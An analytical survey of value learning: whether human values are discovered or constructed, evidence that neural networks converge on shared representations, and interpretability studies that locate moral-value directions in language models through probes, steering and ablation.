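The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from Maya's behaviour. A supporter of the construction view can take this to mean that her values depend partly on the assumptions of whoever interprets her, but the theorem doesn't establish that. One account of her behaviour, such as that she is shy, could still be true even though the behaviour doesn't reveal which account is.

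The result raises a problem for anyone who expects a system trained for prediction to find human values. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes working out what people want, in order to satisfy them, from predicting what they will do. An AI might predict that Maya will decline the cake without representing whether this is a mistake. One commenter's example from ice hockey suggests that separating wants from skills can still help with prediction. When the teams change ends after the first period, a model that represents which goal each team is attacking has to update only that. This is a good reason to expect a capable learner to represent people's goals, but it is less clear that the learner would separate Maya's goals from her mistakes as she would.

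### Evidence from language and brains

A supporter of the discovery view can reply that we have much more evidence than Maya's choices. After the party she might tell a friend that she had wanted some cake but felt awkward, and most people would take this as strong evidence that she was shy. However, speaking is also behaviour, so a sceptic could add to the perverse account that she always misdescribes what she wants. To rule this out, we have to assume that people usually know what they want and often tell the truth about it. That is very reasonable, but it is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

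Evidence from the brain can help us distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. If Maya's brain contained nothing like a fixed rule for declining cake in company, we could reject the indifferent account as a description of how she works. If a scan also showed that she expected to enjoy the cake and became anxious when her colleagues looked at her, this would favour the shy account over the weak-willed one.

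We would still have to decide which processes in her brain count as wanting. One way is to treat the brain's reward signals as evidence about a person's values, as Wentworth and Lorell propose. We might also assume that what people want changes more slowly than what they believe. A few assumptions like these might be enough to single out one account, but they might not be if desires, habits and beliefs are too closely entangled in the brain.

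An AI may also learn the assumptions from people. Novels, letters and gossip contain many explanations of why people act as they do, and an AI trained on them could learn to explain Maya's refusal much as her friends would. This makes Armstrong and Mindermann's result less worrying in practice, but the AI would also learn from people who disagree about such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

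Developers can also ask people directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* cites the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations as one reason to use feedback instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare a system's outputs, and developers train it towards the kind people prefer. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that this also requires a model of how people make their comparisons. If the model is poor, the system may learn the wrong reward function.

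Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether developers could influence people to express their preferences in the way the model assumes. On the discovery view, this influence helps people report the values they already have more accurately. A supporter of the construction view would ask whether it also changed those values.

### Noisy readings of a stable quantity

People's answers in psychological studies might vary around stable preferences, just as a thermometer's readings can vary slightly even when the temperature is fixed.

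Repeated choices do show this kind of variation. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 study in which people could accept or refuse a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents. One participant always refused when the possible prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, the participant sometimes accepted, and did so more often as the prize grew.

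In two experiments, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated what a bet was worth to someone from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. For example, if the person took the bet about half the time when the alternative was $5, the bet was worth about $5 to them. These estimates mostly agreed with the person's choices between bets. The familiar reversals largely disappeared, and those that remained were small.

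This is good evidence that people's choices reflect something stable. But when Loomes and Pogrebna asked the same people to value the bets directly, the reversals returned in full. People's choices were fairly consistent, and so were their valuations, but the two did not match. Repeating the measurements would not remove this mismatch, just as taking more readings would not reconcile a thermometer that reads about 20°C with one that reads about 25°C.

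Slovic warns against assuming that choices reveal people's real preferences and that direct valuations are biased, as a supporter of the discovery view could argue. Researchers often say that people "overprice" the long shot, but the term means only that people ask more for it than a sum they would choose over it, not that the choice is their true preference. Choices can also be less stable than valuations. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* finds that changes of context, such as adding a third option, affect people's choices more than what they say they would pay.

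The markets that eliminated reversals don't show which view is right either. Feedback may have helped people discover what they had wanted all along, or losing money whenever they were inconsistent may have taught them to construct consistent answers. To tell these explanations apart, we could train separate groups in different ways and see whether they ended up with the same preferences.

### Hard choices and commitment

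*Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025), a workshop draft, takes a position between the two views. In many choices one option is better, and a person or a machine can be right or wrong about which. In hard choices, neither option is better and they are not equally good, but we can still compare them. Chang calls such options "on a par".

The main argument for parity concerns small improvements. Suppose a donor is choosing between two charities and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra hundred mosquito nets from one of them should settle the choice, but often it doesn't. The charities can still be compared, since the donor can think about them sensibly and would easily reject a much worse one.

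Chang argues that such a choice can stay hard even with full information, whereas many technologists would put the difficulty down to uncertainty. In Chang's example, a person can taste two very different teas, know exactly how each tastes to them, and still find neither tastier. Making one slightly better might not change this. Chang also doesn't think the problem is vague language. We can settle whether a vehicle is a "bus" by arbitrarily picking a more precise definition, but it would be wrong to choose a foster home for a child arbitrarily.

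The tea example is not conclusive. If people compare tastes imprecisely, they may not notice that one tea is slightly better, or notice a slight improvement to the other. Chang accepts that parity may be the wrong explanation of hard choices, but thinks AI systems should be able to recognise such choices either way.

According to Chang, a person facing a hard choice can commit to one option and so give it value it did not have before. Someone who commits to a life with Harry may make it true that Harry is the best partner for them, although nobody could have discovered this beforehand. If they instead drift into a life with Harry, choosing him for good reasons but without committing, he remains on a par with the other possible partners.

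Chang applies this to an AI that helps a firm with hiring. Arun is more productive, Bing is more creative and works better in a team, and the AI reports that they are on a par. If the hiring committee commits to productivity, the AI from then on gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead. When it later compares Charlie with Delicia, it ranks Charlie higher because he is marginally more productive. Without the earlier commitment, that would have been another hard choice. The firm's values therefore depend on which hard choices it has faced and in what order.

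The AI also should not change the weights until the committee has actually made the commitment. Even if the AI could predict the commitment perfectly, changing the weights early would rank Charlie above Delicia when, by the committee's actual values, they were still on a par. Even an accurate prediction of what people will value doesn't show what they value now, which is a stronger claim than that values are hard to predict.

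Chang's position also affects how we should interpret disagreement. When judges give different sentences for similar crimes, researchers often treat the variation as noise around a correct answer. Chang accepts that some of it is noise but thinks some arises because several sentences are on a par. An AI that averaged the judges' decisions to remove the noise would treat a hard choice as if it had one correct answer.

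Chang thinks the answers in easy cases are about what is valuable, which may differ from what a person prefers. A thoroughly selfish man, for example, might keep his preferences even after correcting all his factual mistakes. But someone who accepts only claim B could adopt the same structure and say that there are facts about most of what people value, and that people settle the rest by committing.

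### What each view predicts

The two views make different predictions about what researchers will find inside AI systems and how value learning will go. The last column of the table lists results that both views predict, so these results can't help us decide between the views.

| Question | Discovery view | Construction view | Both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Representations** | | | |
| Do independently trained learners agree about value? | Increasingly, even about difficult trade-offs | Only where people have settled answers, or where the learners share data and methods | Learners trained on similar human text often agree |
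| Is value one structure or several? | One, or several with definite trade-offs between them | Several, with many trade-offs left open | A learner can represent different kinds of value separately |
| Does what researchers find depend on their method? | Less and less as methods improve | Yes, even when the methods are equally good | Poor methods give conflicting results |
| Does it hold up far from the training data? | Yes, if the learner has found the real pattern | Not where people have no settled answer | Weak learners fail in unfamiliar cases |
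| **Value learning** | | | |
| How much feedback does a learner need? | A limited amount, after which it can infer the rest | More whenever new kinds of choice arise | Early feedback helps a great deal |
| Does disagreement shrink with better models? | Yes, towards zero | Yes, but only down to a certain level | It shrinks at first |
| Does the order of the questions matter? | Less and less as evidence accumulates | Yes, and the effect can last | It can affect individual answers |
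| Must designers make choices that no data can settle? | A few, mostly about what counts as evidence of values | Many, including some about what the values are | They must choose whose values to learn |

Networks that learn from much the same human writing could agree about values because they share that writing, even if values are constructed. In the same way, umpires trained at the same school would make similar calls even if there were no fact about a pitch until somebody called it. Agreement would be better evidence for the discovery view if the networks had learned from different societies and still agreed about questions that none of those societies had settled.

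Finding several structures would not refute the discovery view. A person could value honesty and kindness separately and still have a definite preference about how much honesty to give up for kindness. The construction view predicts that people will often lack such a preference, or that it will vary with how they are asked.

How much feedback a system needs to learn a person's values depends on whether those values depend on one another. If a thousand of Maya's preferences follow from twenty basic values and her beliefs, a system that knew her beliefs would need evidence about only the twenty values. De Font-Reaulx expects values to be structured this way. But if Maya constructs some of her preferences only when a choice arises, even a complete record of the past would not contain them.

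Disagreement between models is informative mainly if researchers track it over time. Suppose two models each learn from n answers, and that they disagree about a share of new questions equal to

c + 1/√n

Here c is the share of questions on which the models would still disagree however much they learned. On the discovery view c is 0, so the models disagree about 10% of questions after 100 answers and 1% after 10,000. If the construction view is right and c is 8%, they disagree about 18% of questions after 100 answers and 9% after 10,000. A single measurement of 10% would fit either view, since the models would reach it after 100 answers in the first case and 2,500 in the second. Researchers would need to see whether disagreement kept falling or levelled off as the models improved. Even then, a steady level of disagreement might only mean that both models were missing the same kind of evidence.

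Researchers could test the effect of question order by asking randomly chosen groups the same questions in different orders, then giving everyone the same information and time to reflect. If the groups' answers converged, the early differences would look like measurement error. The order would have helped determine what people valued if their answers still differed, as Chang expects when people commit to one option in a hard choice.

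Chang's position combines the two sets of predictions. Better models should increasingly agree on easy choices and need little further feedback on them. Disagreement should persist over hard choices, where a better model would only be better at recognising that somebody has to choose.

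## Do separately trained networks learn the same concepts?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks with different designs and different training data should form many of the same concepts. Researchers have tested this mainly on everyday things such as dogs and cars. If networks formed different concepts even of these, we would have little reason to expect them to share a concept of what people value.

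### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare two networks by looking at how each one relates items to one another, such as whether both place dogs close to wolves and far from teapots. They can't compare the networks number by number, because each has its own coordinates. One may represent a picture with 768 numbers and the other with 4,096, and the fifth number in one list doesn't correspond to the fifth in the other.

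A popular measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. A researcher gives both networks the same n items. For each item i, she lists the k other items that the first network represents most similarly, and does the same for the second network. Then

overlap(i) = (number of items on both lists) / k

The final score is the average over all n items. It is 1 if the two lists always match and 0 if they never share an item. To compare a vision network with a language network, a researcher can use captioned pictures, giving the picture to the vision network and the caption to the language network.

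Suppose one of 1,024 pictures shows a lighthouse, and k is 10. The vision network's list might include a chimney and a water tower, which look like lighthouses. The language network's list might include a harbour and a shipwreck. If the lists share only three pictures, all of other lighthouses, this picture scores 0.3.

Two unrelated networks would share a few neighbours by chance, so their expected score is k/(n − 1) = 10/1023, or about 0.01.

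Nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure because it compares only the two short lists. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that compares the two networks' tables of similarities between every pair of items.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper compared 78 vision models with different designs, training methods and data. Models that could do more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar internal representations.

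Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of each item's ten neighbours matched. This is about 16 times the score expected by chance, but far below the maximum of 1. They left open whether the gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

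"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also showed how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, such a network represents the similarity of a and b, up to a constant, as

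log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose kettles and cups each appear in 1% of scenes, and both appear in 0.2%. If they were independent, both would appear in only 0.01%, so they occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts. The similarity is log 20, or about 3. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, a network would get the same number from pictures as from text.

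Real pictures and descriptions don't carry exactly the same information. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, it is easy to write "I believe in the freedom of speech" but hard to photograph it. They expect two networks' representations to match only to the extent that their inputs share information. This limit matters for values because many of the things people value are just as hard to photograph.

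*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that two networks learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their data show the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of that world. Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next word, which is an inefficient way to reach agreement with vision models. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained by a different method, agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

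### What survived the re-tests

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that networks that represent each item with more numbers get higher CKA scores even when they have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers from the two networks, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

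Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that pictures no longer go with their own descriptions, and compute the best match again. After many shuffles, they find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and treat it as the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A score below the threshold counts as 0. For example, an observed score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would give a corrected score of 0.14.

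Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models agree more about which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they agree more about the overall layout.

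Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections.

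When Koepke and colleagues kept each list at 1% of the collection, the score between vision and language networks stayed stable as the collection grew. Both kinds of network group cars with other cars, but they differ in which cars they place closest together. Adding detail to captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models did not continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traced this largely to poor captions. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with vision models was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59.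 Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement.

With the better captions, overlap between vision and language rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 items and lists of ten, so their results do not show agreement about fine distinctions.

Networks may match more closely in the directions between concepts than in the concepts' positions. Two maps of a city can have different centres and still show the station to the north of the cathedral. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 vision and language models. For each pair, it put both sets of activations into a standard form, rotated one to fit the other as well as possible, and tested whether the step from "cat" to "dog", say, pointed the same way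 in both. A score of 1 means the two steps point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Pair of models | Agreement on directions between concepts | Agreement on positions of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| One of each | 0.49 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.91 corresponds to an angle of about 24°, and 0.49 to about 61°. Untrained networks scored near zero on directions, so the agreement comes from learning. The agreement is strong between language models but much weaker between language and vision.

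### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks share concepts, it should be possible to translate between them. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for networks that turn a passage of text into one list of numbers, called an embedding. They gave a million passages to one network and a million different passages to another, so their method, vec2vec, had to learn to translate between the two sets of embeddings without any examples of the same passage in both.

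Vec2vec translates embeddings between two networks, much as someone might match two unlabelled maps by the pattern of their roads. During training, a separate network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec learns to produce translations that it can't distinguish. Translating an embedding to the other network and back must also return roughly the original, and passages that were close together must stay close. In a test on one pair of networks, removing any of these requirements reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

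Jha and colleagues measured accuracy by checking whether each translated embedding was closer to the right passage than to any of 8,191 others. Between networks built on different base models, this was true 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair. Without translation, the success rate was about zero.

This bears on the worry that one agent's model might contain another's concept in a form as hard to extract as an encrypted message. For these networks, a computer can find the translation from one to another.

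The method learned from questions and Wikipedia passages, and it also worked well on tweets for most pairs of networks. But on hospital records, accuracy between networks with different base models ranged from 1% to 60%. Accuracy in translating to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on pictures, ranged from almost zero to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. They limit their claim to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data.

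### A shared world or shared data?

Networks could agree because they have all discovered how the world is organised. They could also agree because they have all learned from people.

Vision models learn mostly from photographs of things people thought worth photographing, taken with cameras that record roughly the light our eyes can see. Language models learn from what people write, often about the same things. People photograph and write about a car as a single object, so networks trained on either photographs or text will probably learn the concept "car". On this deflationary reading, both networks have learned how humans divide up the world at the scale humans live in. A network trained only on simulations of quantum particles might form concepts that match none of ours.

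More varied data might not solve this problem. A defender can argue that a network also trained on satellite images, medical scans and proteins would have concepts that depend less on any one human viewpoint, but people also built the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them. A network that learned from everything might end up with a patchwork of representations instead of a single one, just as physicists use different theories at different scales, which do not always fit together smoothly.

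This is a good reason to doubt that all learners will converge on one final representation of reality. It is a weaker objection to natural abstractions, because each part of the patchwork could have its own, if every learner that dealt with that part found the same ones.

Networks also share much of their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models look even more alike than trained ones, and concludes that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared architecture and data. This seems to conflict with Shang and colleagues, who found scores near zero for untrained networks. Different measures may explain the conflict, since *Convergence Without Understanding* uses CKA, which can be high for networks that have nothing in common.

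A cleaner test keeps the network's design fixed and changes only the data. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained the same vision network from scratch on ten million ordinary photographs, ten million satellite images or ten million microscope images of cells. They measured how well each network's activations predicted people's brain activity in response to the same pictures. Training on ordinary photographs produced the most brain-like representations. This supports the deflationary reading, although the test pictures were also ordinary scenes, which put the other two networks at a disadvantage.

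There is also evidence that networks can converge without human text. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some models receive a molecule as a string of symbols and others receive the positions of its atoms, but even across these two kinds, the representations were similar to a significant extent. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. The way people write about molecules can't easily explain this, although scientists chose the data and produced much of it by simulation.

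But Edamadaka and colleagues also found that training data influenced a model's representations more than its architecture did. When they gave the models structures very unlike any in their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. The representations were similar because they had all lost the same distinctions. Two AIs could similarly agree about an unfamiliar moral question because neither had learned anything that would help answer it.

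### Why agreement about value is weaker evidence

Cars leave traces that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them, so researchers could train one network on radar or the sound of traffic and another on text, then check whether both formed the same concept of a car. What people value shows up only in what they say, do and feel, and language models learn about it mostly from an overlapping body of human writing. That shared text could lead the models to agree about values even if values were constructed.

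We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose we begin with even odds that value is a natural abstraction. If it is, two language models will agree about value with probability 0.95. If it isn't, their shared reading will still make them agree with probability 0.9. When we find that they agree, the probability that value is a natural abstraction becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 0.51

so we have learned almost nothing. Now suppose the two models had learned from quite separate sources, and the probabilities of agreement were 0.8 and 0.2. Finding that they agreed would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8.

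If different models' representations of value match only as coarsely as vision and language models' representations of cars do, the models might all place kindness near honesty and far from cruelty but still differ in how much honesty they would give up for kindness. The discovery and construction views make different predictions about such trade-offs, so a high score on a coarse measure would not help us choose between them.

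A developer who wants an AI to understand people may be satisfied if it learned human concepts from human data. But she would then be relying on developers continuing to train AI that way. If later systems learned mainly from simulations or from other AIs, their concepts could drift away from ours.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could train copies of one language model on writing from societies that had little contact with each other, and compare the copies on trade-offs that none of those societies had discussed. But finding enough writing would be difficult, and many societies have borrowed one another's stories and religions.

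A more demanding test would use a learner that had never seen human text, which might instead learn to predict what people do next from silent video, their movements and their heart rates. Researchers could fit a rotation from this learner's internal representations to a language model's, using only neutral concepts such as furniture and weather. They could then test whether the same rotation mapped the step from "what this person avoids" to "what this person seeks" in one learner onto the same step in the other. If it did, the two learners would share something about value that neither could have copied from the other's data.

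A learner trained on silent video would still have watched humans, so finding a concept of human values in it would support only the more modest claim that anyone who deals with humans forms that concept. Failing to find the concept would be harder to interpret, because silent video may contain too little information about what people value, just as a photograph contains too little about freedom of speech. Before drawing a conclusion from such a failure, researchers would have to show that the learner could predict people's choices well in new situations.

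## How language models represent moral and other value

Language models learn about value from much the same human writing, so agreement between them proves little. Researchers can learn more by looking inside a model to see whether it represents value at all, whether it has one representation or several, and how accurate they are. Most look for directions in the model's activations, as in the earlier example of pictures with and without trees.

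### Finding and testing a value direction

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) computed a direction for moral value from 48 sentences about good actions, such as smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and 48 about bad ones, such as setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. They averaged a model's activations over each set and subtracted the average for the bad actions from the average for the good ones. They did this separately for each of the successive layers in which the model processes text.

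The subtraction gives a direction even if the model has no concept of morality. If the good sentences happened to be longer, for example, the direction might only track length. Cho and colleagues therefore tested the direction on 464 other scenarios that people had rated for morality, and found that scores along it correlated with the ratings. They also scored animals, US states and kinds of weather along it, and found no significant correlation with size, temperature or wetness.

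This shows that the activations contain information about morality, but the model might not use it. To find out, researchers change the activations while the model is working and see whether its answers change. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to have length 1, the two main methods are

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h · v)v

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction v to the activations h, and ablation removes the component of h along v. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 5), which gives a score of 7. Steering with α = 2 raises the score to 9. Ablation changes h to (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. Cho and colleagues found ordinary ablation unreliable, so they subtracted twice as much, which turns a score of 7 into −7.

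They tried this on Qwen2.5 7B. Reversing the moral direction lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. The direction therefore affects the model's moral judgements, but the model must also rely on information that the reversal left in place.

### Five moral foundations in fourteen models

Psychologists disagree about whether morality has one basis or several. According to Moral Foundations Theory, people have at least five distinct moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory reduces them all to harm. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text. The other seven were versions of the same models that developers had trained further to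 follow instructions, a step called post-training.

For each foundation, Yu and colleagues used about 200 one-sentence scenarios. In one care scenario, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. They compared the scenarios for each foundation with others in which someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral. This comparison makes it less likely that a direction represents only that someone is behaving in a way they shouldn't.

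They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In every base model, posts about each foundation tended to score higher on its direction than comparison posts did, so the models had learned something about all five distinctions just by predicting text. But the scores overlapped a great deal. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate, yet in a typical base model a post about authority outscored a comparison post only about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure for loyalty was 56%. These results come from whichever layer separated the posts best, so they somewhat overstate the separation.

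Post-training affected the directions differently in each model. It separated care more clearly in Llama 3.1 8B, separated all five foundations less clearly in Qwen2.5 7B, and made little difference to Llama 3.1 70B. A developer who had located a moral concept in a base model would have to check it again after post-training.

Yu and colleagues also used these directions to steer the models while the models answered a questionnaire about moral attitudes. The answers shifted as expected in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, roughly in proportion to how much of the direction was added. Steering lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. These results are good evidence that the directions influence what the models say about morality.

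Finding several separate directions is evidence against the idea that these models represent value as one thing, but not against the discovery view, which allows for several values with definite trade-offs. It is doubtful that there are exactly five distinct directions, since those for loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models. Moral Foundations Theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty and authority with sanctity, but in 12 of the models fairness was closer to authority than to care. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that the theory's grouping also varies between human societies, so the mismatch may reflect a fault in the theory rather than in the models.

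### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

Cho and colleagues tested whether language models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar, as people easily do. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, each in four versions with increasingly bad grammar. Morality and grammar therefore varied independently across the 68 sentences. People's ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.05, while the correlation for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.46.

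The model's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings, but its grammar ratings were inaccurate. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 for grammar to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water.

Cho and colleagues then wrote another 68 sentences that combined the same actions with irrelevant objects of different prices. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation might wear a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega. Qwen2.5 7B's estimates of the objects' value depended much more on the morality of the actions than on the objects' prices.

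Other models did better. The table shows how closely each model's grammar and price ratings followed the right standard, and how closely they followed human moral ratings:

| Model | Grammar ratings: match with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: match with morality | Price ratings: match with actual price | Price ratings: match with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
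| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

In the last three models, morality has essentially no effect on grammar ratings, but it still affects price ratings. Cho and colleagues found neither effect in the large closed models they tested. Models can therefore avoid the confusion, but size alone doesn't explain which ones do, since parameter count had almost no correlation with the grammar effect.

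One possible explanation is that immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual, and the model responds to that. Cho and colleagues checked this with sentences that were equally predictable at every level of grammar. Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40.

Ablation gave stronger evidence. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. Its grammar ratings improved too, apparently because moral information had been interfering with both. Base models showed the same overlap in their activations, so post-training isn't needed to produce it. Cho and colleagues suspect the overlap arises because people use words like "good" for many different things.

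These results support the hope that researchers can locate a concept of moral value in a model. The moral ratings were accurate, and bad grammar and high prices hardly affected them. But people value much more than morality. If a developer wanted an AI to learn how much people value their possessions, the direction she found might partly represent whether the owner was a good person.

### Default values and prompted values

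The directions in these studies come from sentences given to a model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the values that models express in their own replies. It uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes benevolence, power, security and tradition.

Han and colleagues gave models thousands of questions that people had asked chatbots. In one condition the models had no special instructions, and in the other they were told to prioritise a particular value. Another language model judged whether each reply expressed that value. For each condition, they then took the average activations for replies that expressed the value and subtracted the average for replies that didn't. This gave two directions for each value, one for a model's default behaviour and one for its prompted behaviour.

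The two directions partly overlapped. To see how much the overlap mattered, Han and colleagues removed from each direction the part that lay along the other, then steered Qwen2.5 7B with what remained. The table shows the average change in its answers to an English questionnaire with a six-point scale:

| Direction | Whole direction | After removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.86 | +0.23 |
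| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.31 |

Nearly all the effect of the default direction came from the part it shared with the prompted direction. The prompted direction also had a substantial unshared part, which was similar for all ten values. Steering with this unshared part helped models follow some instructions unrelated to values, such as which grammatical gender to use in a translation. A researcher who told a model to value tradition and then looked for the "tradition" direction would therefore find a mixture of tradition and instruction-following.

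Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. The part shared by the default and prompted directions roughly reproduced this arrangement, while the differences between them did not. This is more impressive than finding ten separate directions, because the method extracts each value by itself and doesn't specify which should be neighbours.

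However, the circle may partly reflect how the second language model interprets Schwartz's values. If it labeled many of the same replies as expressing both benevolence and universalism, the averages for the two values would be similar, and so would their directions.

The directions also represent what a model tends to express, which may differ from its representation of what humans value. Similarly, a novelist can write a convincing miser while knowing that most people aren't misers.

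### Do researchers find only the categories they bring?

All three studies start with a theory and look for its categories in the model, which makes it hard to tell whether the model itself organizes morality that way or the researchers imposed the categories. Someone who sorted the same scenarios into wrongs committed indoors and wrongs committed outdoors would probably find a direction for that distinction too. This would show that the model can distinguish indoors from outdoors, but not that location is a foundation of morality.

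*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how language models represent morality. The study used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Six probes, one for each moral foundation (the usual five and liberty), learned to distinguish sentences about that foundation from neutral sentences, and each reached perfect accuracy in at least one layer of a small model. But six probes for unrelated categories, such as tense and topic, did too. High accuracy is therefore easy to get, and tells us little about which categories are important to how the model works.

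A model could contain the information needed to separate the foundations but organise these sentences mainly in some other way, such as by subject or style. Researchers could test this by grouping the activations without using the labels and checking whether the foundations reappear. If they don't, the foundations might still be real, because grouping without labels picks out the largest differences between sentences, and a real moral distinction might be smaller.

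Researchers are less likely to create relationships between directions by accident. The six moral directions pointed partly the same way, with an average cosine of 0.26, or an angle of about 75°. The six unrelated directions were almost exactly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.013. This suggests that the moral directions share a component, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether it could be emotional intensity rather than morality.

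Even this kind of result depends on the comparison sentences. In the main experiment, each category had its own closely matched neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson instead compared six non-moral categories with a single shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53. The increase came from the design of the experiment, but researchers could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a common concept.

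Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, compared rival moral theories inside the same models. They trained probes on moral questions about duties, consequences, character, justice and common sense, then tested each probe on the other kinds of question. If models had only one dimension from good to bad, every probe should have worked about equally well on every kind of question. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe for duties was right 67% of the time on questions about character, but the probe for common sense was right only 51% of the time on questions about justice, which is close to guessing.

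This seems to support several kinds of moral value, but Xu and colleagues later found that the probes' predictions changed a great deal when the test questions were reworded without changing their meaning. The probes had partly learned the style of each set of questions, which could also explain why the probes transferred so badly. Steering along the probes' directions made the models favour option A or option B, but didn't make their moral answers more accurate. *Where Paths Split* (2026) also compares duties with consequences, and reports only modest separation between them in a Llama model.

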